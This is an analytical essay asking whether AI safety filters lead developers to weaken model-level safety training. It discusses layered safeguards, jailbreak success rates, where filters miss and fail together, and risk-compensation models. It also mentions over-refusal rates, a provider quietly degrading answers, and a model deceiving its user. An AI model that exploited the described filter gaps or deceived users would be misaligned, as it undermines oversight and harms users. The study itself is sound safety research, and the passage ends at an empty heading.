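# Do safety filters weaken the safety training of AI models? The compensation hypothesis and its evidence

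## Safety training, filters and the claim that one weakens the other

Companies that run AI chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT use two main methods to keep them from helping people do serious harm. They train the underlying model to decline dangerous requests, and they add filters, which are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model writes, and can block either. The compensation hypothesis is that having filters leads developers to put less effort into making the model itself safe. If it is true, the model behind the filters is less safe than it would have been if the developer had not built them.

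The compensation hypothesis, which is not an established term, is an argument assembled from several fields, including the economics of safety regulation, the psychology of shared responsibility and technical work on AI safeguards. A related paper, *Alignment Backfire* (2026), applies to language models the public health idea of risk homeostasis, which holds that people who get a safety device take more risks until the danger they perceive returns to its previous level. However, that paper deals with how groups of AI systems behave after a safety intervention, not with how much work developers put in.

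Developers describe their safeguards as layers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, an account of preparing the model GPT-6 Astra for release, lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection of abuse. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth and holds that combining safeguards strengthens protection overall. That is surely right if adding one layer leaves the others as strong as they were, but according to the compensation hypothesis, adding a layer weakens the others.

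### What happens to a request

One person might ask a chatbot why a reaction runs faster when heated, while another asks how to make a nerve agent. In *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic makes a similar distinction for its chatbot Claude, which should help with college chemistry homework but not with the synthesis of Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled list in the treaty against chemical weapons.

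An input filter scores each message before the model answers. The homework question gets a low score and goes through. An output filter scores the explanation as the model writes it, the score stays low, and the student reads the answer without learning about either check. The request for the nerve agent should get a high score, and the input filter then stops it before the model writes anything. If the score is too low, the request reaches the model, and a well-trained model declines. If the model starts to comply instead, the output filter can still cut the answer off. The recipe reaches the user only when the input filter, the safety training and the output filter all fail on the same request.

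What the user sees depends on which layer acted. When the model refuses, it declines in ordinary text and may offer an alternative. When a separate filter blocks the reply, the block replaces the answer or cuts it off. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for programmers, a classifier block arrives with a marker that the reply ended in a refusal, while the model's own refusals arrive as standard text. According to Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, however, both carry this marker, and only an extra field distinguishes them. That field can be empty, so on their account even a programmer cannot always tell which layer acted.

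A fallback sends a flagged request to a weaker model instead of blocking it. Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that when its filters flag a request to Opus 5 as possible offensive hacking, the service reruns it on the older and less capable Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, have no fallback. The filters check everything the model reads, so a web page or an attached file can trigger them.

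Some safeguards have been less visible. Willison reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic at first made one model's answers about building frontier AI systems less useful without telling the user, then apologised and switched to visible fallbacks.

Safety training and filters can also each cause over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a harmless request. In *The content policy of the upstream provider message*, a user described how Claude had begun answering a joking question about mosquitoes and a longevity test when a content-policy notice replaced the reply.

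### How developers train the model and the filter

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. Nothing in that stage teaches it to decline a request for a nerve agent. Safety training comes afterwards and broadly uses three kinds of material. The first is examples of good replies, including refusals. Developers adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make such replies more likely. The second is preference feedback: people compare two answers to the same request, and further training pushes the model towards the sort of answer they preferred. The third is a set of written principles that a model uses to criticise and compare answers, replacing some of the human labour. micro1, an AI company, credits human feedback and constitutional training, the method with written principles, with reducing overtly harmful outputs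 while keeping the model useful. All three methods change the weights, so any safety they produce goes wherever the weights go. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, call this the build-time approach, in contrast to run-time monitoring, and consider it brittle.

A filter is usually a smaller language model trained only to tell harmful text from harmless text. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how to build one for biology. Staff write rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, for what the filter should catch and what it should let pass. They generate training data from the rules, train the filter, and check that it still flags dangerous requests. The training set need not be large. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), guard models that write out their reasoning improved quickly as the training set grew from 1,000 to 2,500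 examples, and gained little beyond 5,000. Those tests used public benchmarks, and a filter that must withstand determined misuse takes far more work.

The trained filter gives each text a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which it blocks. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, show what that choice costs. They placed a filter called Jev in front of a small open model and blocked every prompt that scored 0.5 or more. Without the filter the model answered 73.2% of 720 harmful prompts; with it, 2.4%. But refusals on 250 harmless prompts, written to sound alarming, rose from 1.2% to 10.8%. "What is suicide?" scored 0.59 and got no answer. The authors also tried a tiered rule: pass anything under 0.3, block anything from 0.9 up, and for the scores between let the model answer and then score the answer. Harmful prompts answered went up to 5.6% and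 harmless ones refused came down to 4.0%. ("Answered" here means only that a keyword search found no refusal. When one of the authors read 40 such answers, 34 really were harmful.)

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) turns this into a general hypothesis that any attempt to lower the risk remaining after filtering reduces usefulness or ease of use. This is almost true by definition for a given classifier with an adjustable threshold, but a better classifier can improve this tradeoff. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology filter on its model Fable 5 and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests, while the filter still generally caught dangerous material. Some of that gain was easy to get because the company had launched the model with nearly all biology blocked.

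### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented filter in commercial use is Anthropic's. It covers only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes its second generation. The first generation cut the success rate of attempts to get round Claude's safety training from 86% to 4.4%, but it required 23.7% more computing and increased refusals by 0.38%.

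That first design had one classifier for the user's message and another for the model's answer. The new work first replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier, which scores the answer together with the message that prompted it. This caught more than the pair did but took 50% more compute to run. To reduce the compute, the team arranged classifiers in a cascade. A lightweight first stage scores everything and passes only what it flags to a more compute-intensive second stage. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

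The first stage of the final system is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the model's activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes anyway as it reads and writes. The probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from a small Claude model. For those exchanges, the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

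| System | Computing cost (first-generation design = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The paper reports a 40-fold reduction in computing, from 150 to 3.5, relative to the team's own most compute-intensive design rather than Anthropic's previous filter. Compared with the previous filter, the reduction is closer to 30-fold. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1%.

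The refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in which the filter scored live traffic without acting on it. The filter would have refused 0.05% of that traffic. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the first generation's 0.38% and calls it a rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it over all production traffic. Their table also lists the older design at 0.073%, which makes the improvement about a third, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. A developer can still now run a strong filter on one narrow class of harms for very little money and with very few complaints. The 0.05% figure is not comparable with the 10.8% that Cognetti and Krishnamachari found, because they used a broad filter and harmless prompts chosen for being hard.

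### Cases on the border

Probes are hard to classify as either safety training or filters. Khatri and colleagues trained one on the activations of Llama 3.1, an open model with eight billion parameters. The probe has 12.6 million parameters, about 0.16% as many as the model. On two of three benchmarks, it scored 83% and 84% on a measure that combines missed harms and false alarms, in the range of guard models several hundred times its size. A probe functions as a filter because it can trigger a block without changing the model's weights. But it can detect only what shows up in the model's activations, and a developer who retrains the model will probably have to refit the probe.

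System prompts are instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's messages, for instance to avoid a certain subject. They are neither safety training nor filters, because they change the model's behaviour without changing its weights or blocking anything. Google Cloud, in *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, says that filters are a barrier against harmful output but do not directly influence the model's behaviour, and that customers who want to influence it should write system instructions. A system prompt works only as well as training has taught the model to follow it.

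Many firms build products on a model they cannot retrain. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, notes that such teams have only system prompts and filters. In his small experiment, with 50 prompts per test, a general-purpose filter reduced the success rate of well-known tricks against a weakly trained model only from 98% to 90%. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, observe that most closed models sold through a programming interface already come with some built-in safety mechanism. Firms often add their own filter to the supplier's. According to Skill Struck's *FAQ*, its chat product for schools runs pupils' messages through OpenAI's moderation filter before they reach Claude, and the filter flags messages about horror or monsters that would pass in Claude itself. A firm like Skill Struck has no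 safety training to cut back, so the compensation hypothesis can apply to it only indirectly, if the supplier does less safety training because its customers use filters.

### The argument in four premises

Stated in full, the hypothesis with its worrying conclusion needs four things to be true.

1. A filter lowers the value of further safety training.
2. Developers notice this and do less of it.
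3. Nothing outside the firm corrects the shortfall.
4. Filters fail often enough for the weaker bare model (the trained model with its filters switched off) to matter.

The counts in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment illustrate premise 1. On its own, their model withheld an answer to 193 of the 720 harmful prompts. With Jev in front, only 22 harmful prompts reached the model, and it withheld an answer to five. A developer who looked only at the complete system would therefore see little reason to strengthen the model's own tendency to refuse. Cunningham and colleagues make a related assumption in a footnote. They compare two filters that guard two different Claude models, and justify this by saying that the robustness of the whole system depends mainly on the robustness of the classifier.

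Premise 2 is about people and budgets, and it doesn't follow from premise 1. A firm may keep training for reasons unrelated to preventing one more harmful answer, or may never weigh the benefit of doing so. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) gives premise 2 some indirect support. It says developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when its "safety tax", the complexity it adds and the capability it removes, is low. If developers consider a technique's drawbacks, they presumably consider its benefits too, but researchers expect this and have not measured it. Developers could respond to a filter by doing less safety training (crowding out) or by releasing a more capable model (risk compensation).

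Regulators, customers or bad publicity could keep safety training strong even where the firm's own incentives would weaken it, which is why the argument needs premise 3. François and colleagues think that where regulation is unsettled, developers often adopt safety measures because they fear for their reputation. But a developer's reputation can suffer only from what outsiders find out. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* reports that most AI companies publish safety tests either with safeguards in place or without them, but not both. Someone who sees only the filtered system cannot tell that the safety training of the model behind it has weakened. Badly aimed regulation may not help either. In the formal model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak rules imposed only on the firms that adapt a general-purpose model can backfire.

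Without premise 4, moving effort from safety training to filters might be harmless, even sensible, because the effort would do more good there. Anthropic's evidence also suggests that a good filter seldom fails. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final version of Constitutional Classifiers++ in over 1,700 hours and about 198,000 attempts. But that filter covers little besides weapons capable of mass casualties, and Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters* describes its scope as a narrow category of harmful content. The filter's miss rate, the share of harmful items it lets through, is in effect 100% for requests outside that category, so the user gets the bare model's response unless another filter covers the subject.

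## Crowding out, risk compensation and division of labour

A developer that adds a filter may change its other practices in three different ways. It may put less work into training the model to refuse (crowding out). It may release a more capable model, or open an existing one to more people (risk compensation). Or it may plan which harms the filter should handle and which the training should handle (division of labour). All three can look like "relying on the filter", but they are not equally good evidence for the compensation hypothesis.

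Crowding out happens when a safety filter leads developers to put less work into safety training. Suppose a team plans to write 5,000 training examples in which someone tries to trick the model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. A new filter then catches nearly all such attempts in testing, so the manager stops the work at 1,000 examples and moves the staff to another project. The team releases the model with weaker refusals than it would otherwise have had. Developers rarely disclose how much work goes into safety training, so outsiders would struggle to spot a real case.

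Anthropic's release of Fable 5 is a recent example of risk compensation. In April 2026 the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure firms. Two months later it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Anthropic said at the launch that its new safeguards had become robust enough for a general release. Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management, attributed the timing largely to greater confidence in the guardrails (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). A firm that releases a product more widely because it has become safer may be doing what most people would want, but total risk still rises if the wider access adds more risk than the better safeguards remove.

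The same launch also divided the labour between filters and training. Fable 5's filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival system, while other subjects fall mainly to the model's own training. Vetted cyber defenders get the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with the cyber filters lifted. Anthropic planned a similar programme for biologists, with the biology filters off and the cyber filters on. It is hard to train one set of weights to refuse hacking requests from the public and accept them from defenders, but easy to switch a filter off for particular customers. Anthropic therefore has a legitimate reason not to train such refusals too deeply into the weights, though its announcement does not indicate that it trained them less.

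### Which response the hypothesis needs

The compensation hypothesis depends on crowding out, because it is a claim about how much a developer puts into making the model itself safe. Risk compensation alone would not support it, since Anthropic could have trained Fable 5 at least as carefully as its predecessor and still have released it earlier because of the filters. Anthropic's published results weakly suggest that the training was no less careful. In its automated tests for misaligned behaviour, including deception and cooperation with misuse, Mythos 5 showed a low level, similar to the older Opus 4.8. If the new filters had displaced a great deal of training, one might expect a worse result. But the tests measure behaviour rather than effort, and Anthropic ran them itself. It had also been running filters on its models for some time, so the older model is not a clean baseline.

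Risk compensation can, however, make the bare model more dangerous without any cut in training. If two models each comply with one hacking request in fifty, but the newer one can break into systems that the older one could not, each of the newer model's failures does more damage. A filters-off test that only counts refusals will miss this change. Division of labour creates the opposite problem, because a developer that deliberately leaves nerve agents to the filter may end up with a bare model that does as badly in a filters-off test as one whose developer neglected it. The hypothesis is literally true of the first developer, which put less into the model because of the filter, but the worrying conclusion does not automatically follow.

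### Trammell's model of risk compensation

The economist Philip Trammell has worked out how a safety improvement can leave everyone less safe even when nobody makes a mistake. Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, distinguishes crowding out from risk compensation and then models only risk compensation. People outside an AI lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then chooses a level of capability, C, which stands for how able its system is, how widely the lab deploys it, or both. The system either causes a catastrophe or turns out safe, and the chance that it turns out safe (the chance of survival) is

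P = e^(−C/S)

The probability of survival, P, is 1 when C is zero. It falls as C rises, but more slowly when more safety work has been done. The lab's utility is 0 if the catastrophe happens and C + k if it doesn't, where k is how much better the lab considers life without AI than the catastrophe. The lab chooses C to maximise its expected utility, P × (C + k).

Raising C increases the lab's payoff from survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The lab stops raising C when the two rates are equal, at C = S − k, which gives a survival chance of e^(−(1 − k/S)). If S is no greater than k, the lab sets C to zero and survival is certain.

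When k is 0, the lab adds a unit of capability for every extra unit of safety work, so the chance of survival stays at 1/e, or about 37%. Trammell thinks k is more typically positive, meaning that the lab would rather live without AI than suffer the catastrophe. In that case, more safety work lowers the chance of survival. If k is 1 and S is 2, for example, the lab sets C at 1 and survival is 61%. Doubling S to 4 would raise survival to 78% if C stayed at 1, but the lab raises C to 3 and survival falls to 47%.

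Capability triples because the lab needs to double C + k, from 2 to 4, and k does not change. The lab is better off by its own standards, since its expected utility rises from 1.21 to 1.89. Trammell compares the lab to a shopper who likes both carrots and potatoes. If the government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper, and the shopper may buy more carrots and no more potatoes. Likewise, safety work in this model lets the lab have more capability at the same risk, so the lab takes more of it.

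The result also holds without the exponential formula. In a reply to a comment, Trammell tries P = 1 − C²/S with k = 0, and survival is again constant, at two thirds. But the result requires that the lab always has more to gain from a higher C. The table, calculated from his formula, shows what happens when C cannot exceed 3.

| Safety work (S) | Survival if k = 0, no ceiling | Survival if k = 1, no ceiling | Survival if k = 1, C at most 3 |
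|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| 6 | 37% | 43% | 61% |
| 12 | 37% | 40% | 78% |

The lab reaches the ceiling on C at S = 4, so it can no longer respond to more safety work by raising C, and all the benefit goes to increasing survival. Even so, survival only returns to 61%, its level at S = 2, when S reaches 6.

Trammell sees the same U-shape in aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made crashes more common because they made flying worthwhile. Later ones reduced the number of crashes per flight, because passengers would gain little from reckless flying beyond a slightly cheaper ticket. In motor racing, by contrast, going a little faster makes a driver much more likely to win, and Trammell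 reports especially strong evidence of risk compensation there.

For AI, then, much depends on how far safety worries are holding developers back. One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that there was any such "meaningful restraint". Trammell agreed that there wasn't much, but thought there was a good chance that would change. The history of Mythos Preview suggests that it has, at least at Anthropic, which kept the model from the public because of what it could do and released another of the same class when the filters were ready. Trammell also recommends, other things equal, safety work that protects the middling system a lab would release anyway but doesn't make it much safer to release the powerful system the lab is withholding. Fable 5's filters did the reverse, since their purpose was to allow the release of a class of model that had been withheld.

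A lab may also overrate its safeguards. Trammell considers a lab that always believes twice as much safety work has been done as actually has. The lab sets C at 2S − k, and with k = 0 the chance of survival is about 14% instead of 37%. A developer with too much faith in its filter would be in this position.

Trammell's model does not include crowding out, so its results cannot directly support the compensation hypothesis. He sketches a fuller version in which the lab also chooses how much safety work to do itself, and may do less because others have done more, but he sets it aside to keep the logic simple. S is also a single quantity that does not distinguish a filter from a month of refusal training, so the analysis contains no bare model. S comes from outsiders, whereas developers usually build and pay for their own filters. The catastrophe is all or nothing and harms the lab along with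 everyone else, whereas chatbot misuse mostly harms people other than the developer. There is only one lab, and Trammell notes that risk compensation generally looks like a bigger worry in models where several labs race each other.

The model also leaves out delay. Until the lab has built something more capable, extra safety work lowers the risk. Partly for this reason, Trammell expects that compensation is usually only partial, and he says he does not know how large it is for AI. His model proves that full or more than full compensation is possible for a rational lab, but it does not show how often that happens.

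### The case for dividing the work

Some defenders of division of labour think that developers expect too much of the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model lacks. Their main example is a phishing email, which may tell an employee about an urgent deadline and ask her to open an attachment. The text itself isn't malicious, and the model never sees the harmful attachment, so a developer could only prevent the model from writing phishing emails by preventing it from writing emails at all.

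They find the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are about ordinary synthetic biology. A propagandist can have a model summarise true news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model.

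Narayanan and Kapoor's argument mostly does not support filters. The defences they have in mind are email scanners, lists of malicious websites, and analysts who look back over an account's hundreds of queries. A filter that reads one message and one answer has no more context than the model does, so it cannot tell phishing from marketing either, and if it is set to block phishing, it will block marketing too. The argument supports filters only where the developer adds information from elsewhere, as Anthropic does when it lifts a filter for a vetted customer or keeps 30 days of traffic to find attacks spread over many requests.

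A developer could in principle give that information to the model instead. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor object that giving a model extensive access to users' personal data creates new security risks, since attackers may extract the data. They add that they are not against model alignment, which they credit with reducing harmful and biased outputs and making casual misuse somewhat harder. So even these critics of model-level safety do not recommend doing less of it because a filter is present. More recently, in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they have argued for spreading defences across society, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because any single chokepoint is brittle. One company's filter is such a chokepoint, and it does nothing about openly available models, which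 they believe are only months behind the best closed ones.

Robotics offers a closer parallel to the split between training and filters. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single mechanism covers everything that can go wrong when a large general-purpose model controls a robot. A filter on the robot's movements can prevent a collision but cannot recognise when handing someone a knife is dangerous, while a language model that can recognise this is too slow to prevent the collision. The paper proposes a separate safety layer that every command must pass through before it reaches the motors. Its "decision gate" can reject a plan, and its "action gate" can alter a movement.

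They also explain why the gates should not each be as strict as possible. In their example, a robot is carrying a hot pan across a kitchen when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects and children would reject the plan, and the robot would freeze, still holding the pan. Under their scheme, the decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can guarantee a clearance of 1 metre, instead of the 0.3 metres needed just to avoid a collision. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down further away. If the action gate cannot guarantee the distance, the decision gate intervenes.

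Chatbots have a similar problem. A cautious model behind a cautious filter blocks every harmless request that either would block alone, so over-refusals add up. Relaxing the model's refusals on a subject that the filter handles well could therefore benefit users.

The parallel has limits. The paper is a position paper, and nobody has tested its hot-pan scenario. A robot's action gate enforces a measurable distance, while a text filter has to judge meaning. Kim and colleagues also want the guard to share no parameters or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible, so that the two do not fail together. They admit that this is hard to achieve when the guard is a large model. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ falls far short of this separation, because its probe sits inside the guarded model and its second stage is based on Claude. This design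 reduces the compute the filter needs, but an input that confuses the model may well confuse its guard too.

### The case for safety in the weights

The opposing view is that safe behaviour should come from the model itself. As Kim and colleagues describe it, if developers treat safety as a central aim of training, the model's internal representations and decisions will take safety into account, and its safe behaviour will not depend on outside constraints. They reject this view because even a well-trained model will encounter situations unlike its training, and without outside constraints nothing would stop its mistakes from causing harm. This is a good reason to add a filter but not to train less, and they present their guardrails as a complement to retraining.

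Safety in the weights has advantages that filters lack. It covers subjects for which nobody has built a filter, and it remains when the developer lifts the filters for trusted customers, as with Mythos 5, or when someone steals the weights. It can also affect how a model behaves when nobody has asked for harm. If a model deceives its user during a long task, an input filter has no dangerous request to catch, and an output filter trained to recognise weapons chemistry will not catch the deception. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about deliberate misuse, and they expect it to apply less strongly to accidents and other failures.

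*A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies*, another Knight Institute publication, reports a further argument on this side: some outputs are harmful in themselves, so developers can deal with them most efficiently while building the model. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that the right place to intervene varies from case to case, and that blanket statements for or against intervening at the model level are unhelpful. This conclusion is hard to fault, and it implies that a model's weak safety without filters does not by itself show that its developer did anything wrong.

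### When a planned split becomes neglect

Neglect and a deliberate division of labour between safety training and filters can produce the same weights, so we can only tell them apart by looking at how the developer arrived at those weights. In a deliberate division, the developer has measured where and how badly the model fails without the filter, and has accepted those weaknesses after considering how the filter itself can fail.

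By this standard, the public evidence on Fable 5 is mixed. Anthropic clearly knows the danger, since it has said that the model's cyber abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. It has also considered how the filters might fail. It thinks universal jailbreaks (techniques that get round a safeguard across a wide range of requests) are probably impossible to rule out, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. The evidence on measurement is weaker. The main chart of cyber results in the launch announcement comes from runs in which the filters blocked responses and Fable 5 made no progress on the tasks. This is reassuring about the filters, but it doesn't show whether the model would have refused without them. Much better evidence that any weakness was planned would be tests on each filtered subject with the filters off,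 repeated on models from before and after the filter was introduced.

The hot pan example suggests a further requirement, since the decision gate there gives way only while the action gate can guarantee the clearance, and takes over again when the guarantee lapses. A chatbot developer could adopt a similar rule, under which the training team may relax refusals on chemistry while the filter's miss rate stays below an agreed figure, but must restore them if the filter gets worse or covers less. This matters because filters change after launch. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it hoped to narrow the biology filter as soon as possible, and a narrower filter leaves Fable 5 to answer requests that would otherwise go to Opus 4.8. If a developer has relied on such a filter to cover for weak refusals, someone has to check before it is narrowed that the model can handle the requests that will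 now get through, but nobody is assigned that check if the refusals are weak through neglect.

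## When a filter makes further safety training worth less

Premise 1 of the compensation hypothesis is that a filter lowers the value of further safety training. How much it does so depends on whether the filter and the model fail on the same requests. In the simplest case they fail independently, which means that the filter is no more likely to miss a request the model would answer than one it would refuse. Then

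harm reaching users = the model's harmful-answer rate × the filter's miss rate

Suppose a round of training would cut the model's harmful-answer rate from 3% to 2%. Without a filter, users get one fewer harmful answer for every 100 harmful requests. With a filter that misses 5% of harmful answers, they get one fewer for every 2,000 requests, because the filter would have blocked 19 out of 20 of those answers. The same training therefore benefits users one-twentieth as much.

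Economists call two things substitutes when having more of one lowers the value of the other, and complements when having more of one raises the other's value. If a filter's failures are independent of the model's, filters and safety training are substitutes.

### The displacement calculation

An invented example shows how a developer might respond. With an amount of training t, the model gives a harmful answer to a share e^(−t) of harmful requests. Each unit of training costs 1. The developer values the harm at 100 if every harmful request succeeds, and proportionally less if fewer do. If the filter's miss rate is f, the developer wants to minimise

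100 × f × e^(−t) + t

The developer stops training when one more unit would cost as much as the harm it prevents, which happens at t = ln(100f), where t is the amount of safety training and f is the share of harmful answers the filter misses. With no filter, f = 1, so the best t is 4.6 and the model gives harmful answers 1% of the time. With a filter that misses 5%, the best t falls to 1.6 and the model gives harmful answers 20% of the time before filtering. The filter lets through a twentieth of those, so users still receive harmful answers 1% of the time.

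| Invented case | Training (t) | Bare model's harmful-answer rate | Share reaching users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.6 | 1% | 1% |
| Filter misses 5%, training unchanged | 4.6 | 1% | 0.05% |
| Filter misses 5%, training cut to the new optimum | 1.6 | 20% | 1% |
| Developer expects 5%, filter really misses 20% | 1.6 | 20% | 4% |

In the third row, users are no safer than they were without the filter. The developer gets the whole benefit, saving three units of training minus the cost of the filter. In Trammell's model with k = 0, the lab also used up the entire benefit of extra safety work, but by building a more capable system.

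In the last row the developer has overrated its filter, and four times as much harm reaches users as with no filter. Users are worse off than with no filter whenever the true miss rate is above the expected 5%. Developers seem likely to overrate their filters, since they can measure the miss rate only on attacks they know about. A careful developer would allow for this. If it thought there was a 10% chance that someone would find a way around the filter entirely, its expected miss rate would be 14.5%, the best t would be 2.7, and the bare model's rate would be 7% instead of 20%.

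The exact offset in the third row depends on the exponential curve. If the harmful-answer rate were 1/(1 + t) instead, the developer would choose a rate of 10% without the filter and 45% with it, and the share reaching users would fall from 10% to 2.2%. The filter would then protect users, but much less than if training had stayed the same. The bare model becomes less safe under both curves.

Both curves assume diminishing returns to training, which some evidence supports. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard training method with an improved one on three models that had already had safety training. Across three benchmarks, the largest change in the rate of harmful responses was from 6.7% to 3.8%, because the models already refused nearly everything.

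The example treats the burden of training less realistically, since it counts only effort and leaves out the other part of the safety tax, the performance that the model loses. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, measured one form of this loss in five models that handle Arabic. When they trained the models on refusals alone, three of the five refused at least 96% of harmless prompts after just ten training steps. Mixing in helpful examples fixed most of this, but getting from 90% of harmful prompts refused to 95% still meant refusing another 8 to 23 of every 100 harmless prompts. One of the five models stayed below 95% with every mixture they tried. If a filter makes those last five points nearly worthless, a developer therefore has a good reason to stop at 90%, because going further would mean refusing more harmless requests from ordinary users.

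### Easy requests and hard requests

The filter and the model rarely fail independently, because some harmful requests are harder for any safeguard to recognise. The value of a round of safety training therefore depends on how often the filter misses the requests that the training would fix, which may be very different from its overall miss rate.

Suppose a filter misses 1% of easy requests and 50% of hard ones, and 92% of harmful requests are easy. Its overall miss rate is about 5%. Teaching the model to refuse easy requests loses 99% of its value once this filter is in place. But if earlier training has already dealt with the easy requests, the next round will cover the hard ones and lose only half its value. In the invented example, a developer whose remaining failures are all hard should use a miss rate of 50%, which gives a best t of 3.9 and a bare model that fails 2% of the time. If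 it used the overall 5%, it would cut its training far too much.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards fail together. The safeguards checked actions an AI agent was about to take, such as deleting a database, and the test set contained 560 actions they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but both did so 5.2% of the time. When one judge missed an action, the other also missed it about half the time. Choosing judges from different vendors made little difference.

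A judge worked much better alongside a list of 174 fixed text patterns. The patterns alone missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions. Together, the patterns and one of the judges missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang does not claim that they are independent, because the sample was too small to establish it and nobody was trying to get round the checks. An attacker who knew the patterns could easily write an action that matched none of them.

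Yang also extended the pattern list with rules for cloud computing, which cut the list's own miss rate from 13.4% to 10.0%. A team that tested the list alone would have reported good progress. But any three of the four judges together already caught every additional action the new rules caught, so the rules made no difference to what got past the whole system.

The same problem is well known in ordinary software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test by Knight and Leveson of programs that different people had written independently to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. The paper predicts that AI systems will share failures even more, because they learn from much the same data. It cites a study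 of twelve language models in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the protection from several safeguards can depend on whether they fail in the same cases. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different cases from the rest to a more reliable one that fails in the same cases. Their analysis covers ways of training and designing models, not filters, but the advice applies to filters too. A developer that already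 has a filter should direct its safety training at what the filter misses.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) has some evidence on how closely filters and safety-trained models share their failures. It covers seven defences against jailbreaks, one of which was a guard model (a filter based on a language model). The type of harmful behaviour requested accounted for 69% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded, before accounting for which defence was in use. Among the 15 pairs of defences without the guard, the average correlation between failures was 0.585, compared with the 0.487 that shared difficulty alone would have produced. All six pairs that included the guard were less correlated than shared difficulty predicts. This is reassuring about guards in general, but the study tested only one. Guards do depend on safety-trained models in one way, because developers often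 train guards on those models' answers. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that guards can pick up misleading patterns from such data, but they did not test whether guards and models fail on the same requests.

Low correlation between the filter's failures and the model's is good for users, but it also strengthens premise 1. A filter that fails on different requests from the model catches most of what the model still gets wrong, which leaves little for further training to prevent. A developer therefore has the most to gain from cutting safety training when its filter best covers the model's failures. If the two fail on the same requests, the filter adds less protection, and training on the hard requests keeps more of its value.

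### When nothing is displaced

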